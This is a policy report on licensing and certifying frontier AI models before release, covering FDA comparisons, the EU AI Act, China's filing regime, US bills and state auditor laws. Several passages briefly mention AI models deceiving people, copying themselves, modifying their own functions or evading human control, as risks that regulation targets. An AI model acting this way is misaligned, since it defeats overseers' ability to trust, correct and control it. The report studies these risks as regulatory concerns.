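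Carpenter and Ezell see another advantage in the drug industry's dependence on a steady stream of new products, which companies need partly because patents expire. This gives them strong reasons to behave well toward the agency that will judge their next product. *Certified Safe* predicts the same of AI developers, whose models soon fall behind the frontier. A company that the regulator distrusts might face slower and stricter examinations, which would let competitors overtake it. This incentive weakens if a developer believes that its next model will be valuable enough to make later approvals unimportant.

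The comparison is weaker on what a company must prove about its product. A drug has a stated use, and its trial has an agreed endpoint, such as whether patients live longer. Guha and colleagues point out that tests before sale work best when they imitate real use, as crash tests imitate common road accidents. Real use is difficult to imitate for a frontier model, which has no particular task.

The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation, concluded that FDA-style approval suits applications better than the models they are built on. Officials can ask how often a recruitment tool built on Heron ranks job applicants wrongly, but they cannot list every harm Heron itself might cause. For underlying models, AI Now suggests that the way financial regulators handle systemic risk may be more useful, and it would at least require clear documentation of each model and its training data. This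 is a strong argument against certifying frontier models as safe in general, but a weaker one against examining them for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because an application built on Heron may be harmless even if the model is dangerous when other people use it.

AI regulators also lack the experience that drug and aircraft approval draw on. The FDA can estimate the risk of heart problems from a century of records. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and Carpenter and Ezell consider it a poor match for "the world of large samples and well-defined risks". They also warn of what they call the Lucretius problem, in which officials set standards as if the worst harm so far were the worst possible. An AI regulator would be especially prone to this because it would have to write many requirements before any large accident had shown what they should cover.

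Developers also update models often, whereas a pill's contents stay the same while it is on the market. Guha and colleagues ask when an update is large enough to need a new licence. The FDA already faces this question with medical devices that use AI, of which it had approved more than 500 by October 2022. It has begun to let manufacturers describe some future changes in advance so that the original approval covers them. But some changes are excluded, such as using the device on a different group of patients, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the approach would suit frontier models.

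*Certified Safe* proposes letting a developer fix a safety problem in a released model while officials repeat some of the tests, so that a dangerous fault doesn't stay in place for months during an examination. But a developer could use this exception to win approval for a limited version of a model and add riskier abilities afterwards as "fixes". The rules would need to distinguish changes that only reduce what a model will do from changes that add to it.

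The difference in recalls matters most for models whose weights the developer publishes. The FAA grounded every Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024 until inspectors had examined them, and a regulator could similarly order Aldermoor to switch off its chatbot. But it could not recall downloaded weights, so mistakenly approving their publication would be a permanent error. A regulator therefore has good reason to demand stronger evidence before approving the publication of weights, including evidence of what the model can do after other people have fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards.

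### The case against licensing

Opponents can make a strong case from these difficulties alone. Guha and colleagues argue that a licensing agency must decide in advance what earns or loses a licence, and that nobody knows how to write such criteria for frontier models. Without good criteria, an agency would either approve nearly everything or refuse models arbitrarily. Even *Certified Safe*, which favours approval, says that five of the obstacles it lists need much more work, including writing a complete set of requirements and finding reliable ways to show that a model meets them.

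Supporters mostly reply that licensing should wait until it is needed and workable. Anderljung and colleagues would use it only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods seem inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing could be excessive for the models of the time, and they wanted governments to invest first in standards and tests. Guha and colleagues themselves suggest trying "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision before release and officials learn what to ask for. Similar pilots in financial technology helped regulators write rules and communicate with firms. Officials may also manage without precise estimates of risk. They could instead require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided that the remaining risk is not clearly unacceptable. On all these views, a government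 with no reliable tests is not ready to certify that a model is safe. It could still refuse permission to a developer that leaves its weights unprotected, since security reviews are better established.

Delay is a second objection. The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by accepting less evidence. Even 10 months is long for AI developers, who were releasing a new generation of models every one to two years when *Certified Safe* appeared. Delay can also reduce safety. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that people who defend computer networks should get powerful new tools early, and that a general ban on release before approval could keep those tools from them.

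To reduce delay, *Certified Safe* has officials check each result as it arrives instead of waiting for the complete file. This should help with routine cases, but not when a test reveals something unexpected, which is when officials most need time. A statute could allow early release to selected users, such as network defenders, while the examination continues, though this would depend on those users keeping the model secure.

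*Certified Safe* is more tentative about foreign competition, listing the possible effect on America's lead in AI among the problems that need much more work. Guha and colleagues add that it would be hard to stop developers abroad from releasing unlicensed models. If other countries have no similar rule, the American public could face much of the same danger while American companies wait for permission.

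Licensing could also protect the companies that already dominate the market. Guha and colleagues cite one study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million, and another that found makers of new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established firms.

The usual reply is that approval would apply only to very expensive models. *Certified Safe* notes that training a leading model cost more than $100 million in 2024, so the cost of applying would rarely keep a company out, and Anderljung and colleagues would subsidise smaller applicants. This reply is persuasive for companies that train the largest models from scratch, but much less so for companies and researchers who modify published models, especially if the regulator forbids publishing weights because it could never recall them. Guha and colleagues warn that outsiders, who have often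 discovered faults in openly published software, would then find it harder to discover them in models.

Another danger is *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. Anderljung and colleagues think capture is more likely when officials know much less than the companies, as they would with advanced AI. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement, and it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a fraud charge. The FAA was misled despite its decades of experience and large technical staff, so a new agency could also be misled about an AI model that even its developers only partly understand.

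Anderljung and colleagues suggest precautions such as consulting independent experts, moving officials between roles, and making them wait before taking jobs with companies they have supervised. These measures do more to limit favouritism than to close the gap in knowledge, which requires a regulator to have its own technical staff and access to the model.

Guha and colleagues also question whether licensing would address the right danger. They recall that in 2010 people feared amateurs would use synthetic biology to make new pathogens, and that this alarm largely faded when the attacks did not happen. As with registers, they suggest that controlling materials might do more to prevent biological attacks. Anderljung and colleagues agree that companies selling synthetic DNA should screen orders for dangerous sequences, but they want this in addition to rules on models. A government can do both.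 Screening is the better first step if it is cheaper and works whichever model a criminal has used, but it does nothing about cyberattacks or models that evade human control.

Certification before release also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI models produce speech, and that requiring approval before release resembles an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. The objection seems strongest when officials refuse a model because of what it might output, and weaker when they require a developer to guard the model's weights. The article proposes that the government instead support voluntary tests, develop standards, share information and respond quickly to specific threats. This would avoid most of the delay and much of the cost of certification, but developers could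 skip a test or release a model that had failed one.

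## Approval regimes in law and in proposed bills

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a frontier model to pass an official examination before release. China requires approval for chatbots and similar services open to the public, but it tests them mainly for forbidden content. The EU requires checks on AI systems in sensitive fields, and providers can do most of these checks themselves. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed three kinds of federal control, none of which has become law.

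### When a European provider can check its own system

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, before putting the system on the market. EU law has long used this method for products such as toys and medical devices. For high-risk AI, the requirements include risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

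Article 43 of the Act lets providers do the assessment themselves in most sensitive fields, including employment, education and credit. For example, the recruitment firm that built its tool for ranking job applicants on Heron checks its quality management system and the tool's technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It also confirms that how it developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark found on electrical goods, registers the tool in the EU database and starts selling.

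Nobody outside the firm has examined the tool by then, so this is not pre-deployment certification in the strict sense. National authorities can ask for the documentation later. If the tool breaks the rules, they can order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces. The provider can assess its own system only if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise it must go to a *notified body*, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to assess such systems. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and documentation. It can ask for the training and test data, require more tests and, if other methods are not enough, get access to the model inside the system. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the provider cannot sell the system. A certificate lasts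 up to four years, and the provider can renew it after a fresh assessment.

AI built into a product that has its own safety law is assessed under that law's procedure. For example, if a notified body has to examine a medical device, it checks the AI requirements at the same time.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that it planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, even if the system keeps learning after sale. This resembles the FDA's approach to medical devices that use AI.

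### Why the standards were late

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify a figure. *Harmonised standards* are meant to supply that kind of detail. If a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, officials presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. They had begun drafting while legislators were still changing the Act. The organisations also work by consensus among national delegations, which is slow when experts disagree. They could reuse little of the existing international work, much of which concerned how a company manages its own risks rather than how a product might harm people's health or rights.

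The delay mattered most for makers of biometric systems, who would have had to use a notified body because there was no standard to apply. The recruitment firm could still have checked its own tool, but it would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" meant and defend that decision if an authority disagreed.

The EU responded with the 2026 Omnibus, which postponed the duties to December 2027 for sensitive fields and August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin once standards and other support were ready, and no later than those dates. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, but the duties will then begin even if the standards are late again.

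Frontier certification could be delayed even longer. The standards for recruitment tools took years, even though such a tool has one purpose and researchers have studied unfair hiring for decades. The requirements for a frontier model would have to cover dangers that nobody yet measures reliably.

### What the EU can do about a general-purpose model

Heron itself needs no certificate. If it exceeds the EU's compute threshold, Aldermoor must notify the Commission, test the model and protect it from theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Aldermoor can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which commits signatories to send the AI Office a safety report on the model. But it can release Heron without waiting for anyone to approve the report.

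The Commission's main powers apply afterwards, and it has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can demand documents from Aldermoor. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test Heron or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require Aldermoor to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that does not comply faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to give notice of a model.

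Like any recall, such an order would do little once Aldermoor had published Heron's weights. The Commission also has to find the problem before it can act.

### China's filing before launch

China's rules for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, come closer to a licence. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but exempt models that a company or university uses only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and a filing. In practice, the provider applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, which reviews the documents and tests the service before sending the application to the national office.

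Chinese officials published detailed instructions for the assessment in 2024, and these became the basis of a national standard the next year. The provider prepares three sets of questions:

- At least 2,000 test questions cover 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to discrimination and breach of copyright. The provider puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
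- At least 500 questions are ones the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95 percent of those that the provider tries.
- At least 500 more are ones it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of those tried.

The last set discourages a provider from making its model refuse anything sensitive in order to pass. The provider must also inspect a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable.

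Percentages like these may be adequate for censorship, where one forbidden answer among a thousand rarely does much damage, but they would not be adequate for testing catastrophic risks. A model that gave real help with one in twenty requests for help making a nerve agent would still meet a 95 percent refusal rate. The 2024 instructions urge providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the numerical tests were not designed to measure those abilities.

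Chinese law calls the procedure a filing, but scholars often describe it as a licence in effect, because a provider cannot lawfully launch until officials accept the filing. Officials can send an application back for changes, which the provider must in practice make if it wants to launch. After approval, they can still order the provider to correct or suspend its service. By contrast, a provider can submit China's older algorithm filing after launch.

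The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total passed 600 that November. Apps that use an already approved model can go through a simpler local registration, which the regulator counts separately. A government can therefore vet hundreds of AI services before launch. However, these figures are poor evidence of how long a serious examination of a frontier model would take, because many of the approved services are small and the tests serve a different purpose.

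### Three proposals in the United States Congress

Federal testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests. Agencies would have up to 30 days to test a model before its release outside government, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*.

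Three proposals would give the government more power. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and require approval for other advanced AI. A group of senators has been negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. The table shows what each proposal would require before release and what the government could do afterwards.

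| Proposal | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Developer must take part in testing, but the model need not pass | No power to withdraw a model because it is dangerous |
| Sanders and Casar | Government must approve the model | Government could have the model disconnected, changed or disabled |
| Senate draft | Developer may release unless the government blocks it | Unclear from the reported terms |

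### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever the department needed for it, which could include the code, training data and weights. The duty to take part would begin when a developer took steps to start a training run. A developer that did not comply could not sell the model, publish its weights or give anyone outside the company access to it.

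Suppose the department's testers find that Heron can give useful help with a nerve agent. They would send Aldermoor a formal report describing the risks and recommending precautions. If Aldermoor had cooperated fully, it could still release Heron unchanged, because the bill sets no standard that a model could fail. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the scheme as "pre-market approvals", but the bill requires cooperation rather than approval.

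The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill does not define "participate" and sets no time limit for the tests. If officials kept asking for more material, Aldermoor would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day by releasing Heron before it had answered. Over a year, the minimum fine would come to $365 million, or about 60 percent of revenue for a company that earns $600 million. New York's penalty for failing to register is a thousandth of the bill's daily minimum.

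The tests would be meant to estimate the likelihood of a very broad range of "adverse AI incidents", including threats to infrastructure, attempts by a model to deceive its operators, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets. Testers can try to trick a model into helping with a weapon, but it is hard to think of a laboratory test for a model's effect on the labour market.

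Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding. It also argues that the scheme would be regulation in practice, because developers would have to supply information or pay, even though the department would have no formal power of oversight. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, cautions that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough". He also wants the government to collect reports of harm after release. The bill has no standing system for such reports.

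The bill makes most sense as preparation for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This answers part of the complaint from Guha and colleagues that nobody knows how to write licensing criteria, because officials would examine real models before having to write any. However, they might find a dangerous model and have no power under the bill to stop it.

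Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. In June 2026, *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter, still listed that referral as the latest action.

### A ban, a pause and a charter

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence and immediately pause work on other advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

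A charter licenses the company, and the bill would add controls on each model. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. After release, the department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill is the only one of the three proposals that clearly combines approval before release with a power to stop a model afterwards.

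Aldermoor would have to stop work on even the smallest version of Heron, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, until the pause ended. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The new department could have to deal with about three times as many models as it would with the higher threshold, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could set up the department and hire experts, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate.

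Sanders and Casar have defined superintelligence differently in two documents. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that equals people at many office tasks could be banned under the first wording but not the second. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

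Roll Call mentions a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats several similar abilities as part of the definition of superintelligence itself. The legal effect of these terms would depend heavily on how officials interpreted them. Existing models can deceive people in some circumstances, so a broad reading could ban models already on the market.

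Under the bill, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

The sponsors introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Crowell & Moring confirms that they did so in both houses. MeriTalk gives the date as 3 September, but that was when the bill was announced. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published that day by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, calls the legislation "forthcoming", and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed it in mid-September among bills not yet formally introduced. Tom's Guide adds "of 2026" to the name and the sponsors' releases do not, but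 both names refer to the same bill. Tom's Guide reported in early November that it remained in committee.

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules. Even some groups that want regulation withheld their support. Roll Call quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, as preferring "a more measured approach".

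### A power to block release

The Senate draft would let developers release models without approval unless the government intervened. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September 2026 that the draft would create a *duty of care*, a legal responsibility to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge that decision in federal court.

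Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The senators had not published the bill's text when Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described the talks on 14 September, so these terms come from aides, lobbyists and other people close to the negotiations.

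Under the reported draft, a model could go on sale unless officials blocked it, whereas a certification law would require approval first. This would avoid most of the delay that opponents of licensing fear, because officials would hold up only the models that worried them. But officials would need to know about a model early enough to test it and prepare a decision, and the reported terms do not mention a duty to notify them before release. Without one, Aldermoor could publish Heron's weights before the commerce secretary had asked for anything. Requiring developers to file in a register before release would help fill this gap.

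Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Depending on the wording, that could bring the draft closer to the Hawley–Blumenthal scheme, with an added power to block.

It is also unclear whether the government could act against a model already on sale. The reports describe a power to block a "release", which might not include a recall. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is clearer because it would let the commerce secretary suspend the deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

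The draft is also disputed because it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, possibly including biological and nuclear weapons. New York's RAISE Act covers some of the same risks, so part of it might become unenforceable. On 16 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators to let states go further than federal law. The coalition also wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent evaluations, which would leave less room to argue over what is "reasonable".

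According to WLRN, the negotiators were revising a bill that Klobuchar and John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, first introduced in 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) is the December 2024 copy of that bill, S. 3312, which WLRN lists as an Act "of 2024".

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told them that any committee action would have to wait until after the November election. By November he was saying he hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

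### Prospects in the next Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI. To override a veto, supporters would need two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted in favour and all members were present, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

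AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) found that Democrats, too, had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. The leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports. Lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should override state laws.

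### Whether a licence to release a model restrains speech

Even if Congress passed an approval law, developers could challenge it under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published, because they may keep the public from ever judging the material for itself. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would harm national security.

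The closest precedent for AI concerns encryption software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the US government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled that the source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because they gave officials too much discretion. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did, and they never ruled. Opponents of AI licensing can therefore cite the panel's reasoning, but it does not bind any court.

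Supporters of licensing can reply that the law may regulate what software does even if people also use code to express ideas. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that code was speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. The reply seems stronger for model weights than for source code, because programmers read source code to learn how it works and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. A chatbot's answers look like speech, but it is unclear whose. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

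The reply is weaker against a rule about content, such as a requirement that Heron never explain how to make a nerve agent. The government would argue that preventing mass murder justifies the restriction. It made a similar argument in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

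In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before their release. It held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, that courts must be able to review the decision promptly, and that the censor must prove that the film is not protected by the First Amendment. If courts applied the same test to AI models, officials could not leave an application unanswered while they looked for a reason to refuse it.

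Under that test, the Sanders–Casar bill would probably be the most vulnerable of the three. It would require permission for every advanced model and begin with a pause that has no fixed end. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives officials no power to reject a model for the content it might produce, though a developer could object to tests that have no deadline. The Senate negotiators already plan to involve the federal courts, but the reports do not specify whether the government would have to prove its case before blocking a model, or the developer would have to sue to get it released.

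## Private auditors and verifiers as certifiers

Any law that requires officials to judge frontier models needs people who can examine them, and most of those people work for AI companies or a few small research groups. A government can let private organisations examine the models, and supervise those organisations itself, instead of trying to hire the experts as civil servants. The EU already relies on notified bodies this way for medical devices and some biometric systems. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on private examination of AI developers, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill.

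In the complete version of this arrangement, the state approves a verifier, the verifier examines the developer, and the state checks the verifier's work. Private bodies can pay higher salaries than a government agency and change their methods without waiting for new regulations, and developers usually cover the cost. But the state still needs some experts, because an official who cannot tell a good test for biological-weapons ability from a bad one cannot judge which verifiers deserve approval or notice when an approved one becomes less thorough.

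Private examiners can also assess different things. An auditor might check whether Aldermoor follows its own safety framework, but Aldermoor could comply fully with a framework that requires very little. A verifier might judge whether the framework is good enough. Only a certifier of models would decide whether Heron itself meets set criteria.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers behind the register proposals, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the most ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government sets targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that it expects to achieve them. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government then measures the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the targets.

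Suppose one private regulator sends testers to Aldermoor for a month before each release, while a rival monitors the company's systems all year. If both achieve the outcome the government requires, Aldermoor can hire either one. The two firms compete on cost and method, so each has much more reason to invent better tests than a single agency with a fixed rulebook would.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by enforcing the required outcomes, which is feasible when failures are frequent enough to count, as with crashes of driverless cars, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the clients of one private regulator have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and the clients of another have a 0.1 percent chance. The chance of a clean record after ten years is about 90 percent for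 the first and 99 percent for the second. The government would most likely see no catastrophes under either regulator, although one allows ten times the risk. To tell them apart, it would have to study near misses and judge the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise it had hoped they would provide.

### California's laws on auditors

Early drafts of California's Senate Bill 813 would have created something close to a regulatory market. Under the drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have certified AI models and applications under its own plan for reducing risk, and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. In one draft, certification gave the developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft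 weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

Legislators removed the certificates and the legal protection from the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating *independent verification organizations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending them for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading applications or lapses in cybersecurity.

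California will therefore approve auditors rather than certify models or companies' procedures. Developers don't have to hire a designated auditor, and no release depends on an auditor's findings. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. Developers do get one modest benefit from an audit that followed a standard identified under the law. If somebody sues Aldermoor over harm that Heron caused, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Aldermoor can show it to the jury, but the claimant can still argue that it missed the problem.

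A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a register of auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Auditors must file their certifications, a description of their services and the procedure they follow, which the agency will publish. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

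The statute creates a register rather than a licensing scheme, because it gives officials no express ground for refusing a complete application. The agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. The law does not require anyone to have an audit. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier version neither mandated audits nor prescribed how to carry them out. The final version, however, requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

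### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois made audits compulsory but did not set up a system for approving auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers that meet the same compute and revenue tests as in New York. From 1 January 2028, they must hire a third party every year to check that they comply with the law's main duties, which include following their own safety frameworks and publishing a report with each new model.

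The auditor examines a company's procedures and does not certify Heron. Aldermoor can release the model before the audit is finished, or after a bad report. But the auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. Aldermoor then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it must send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The attorney general could use it as evidence of a violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

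Aldermoor redacts the report itself, on much the same grounds as in New York, and officials who ask for it are entitled only to a redacted version. The state may therefore find it hard to judge whether the auditor did a good job, because the audited company has edited the evidence.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts on frontier model safety, but the audit provisions don't require officials to confirm this before the work starts. Neither Aldermoor nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though Aldermoor may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. MultiState points out that the 2028 start gives people roughly a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise.

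### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act comes closest to the complete arrangement. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill sorts frontier developers by size, using revenue and spending over the previous three years (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

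A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, would need an annual audit of compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, would also need a licensed verifier. If Aldermoor has spent $2 billion on AI in three years, it would need only the audit. Under the earlier June draft, it would have needed a licensed auditor. That draft required one for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

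To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The under secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if, for example, its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

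The verifier would assess whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions are good enough, so a developer could not pass just by keeping weak commitments. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to report any material limits on what it saw. At least every six months, it would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold or edit it first.

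Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours this approach because it keeps detailed technical standards out of statute while methods are still changing. But the standard that replaces them is very loose, because it accepts precautions if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects Heron to bring $100 billion of benefits and sees a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so Heron passes, although many people would refuse that risk. A verifier could also reach almost any answer by changing its forecast of the benefits.

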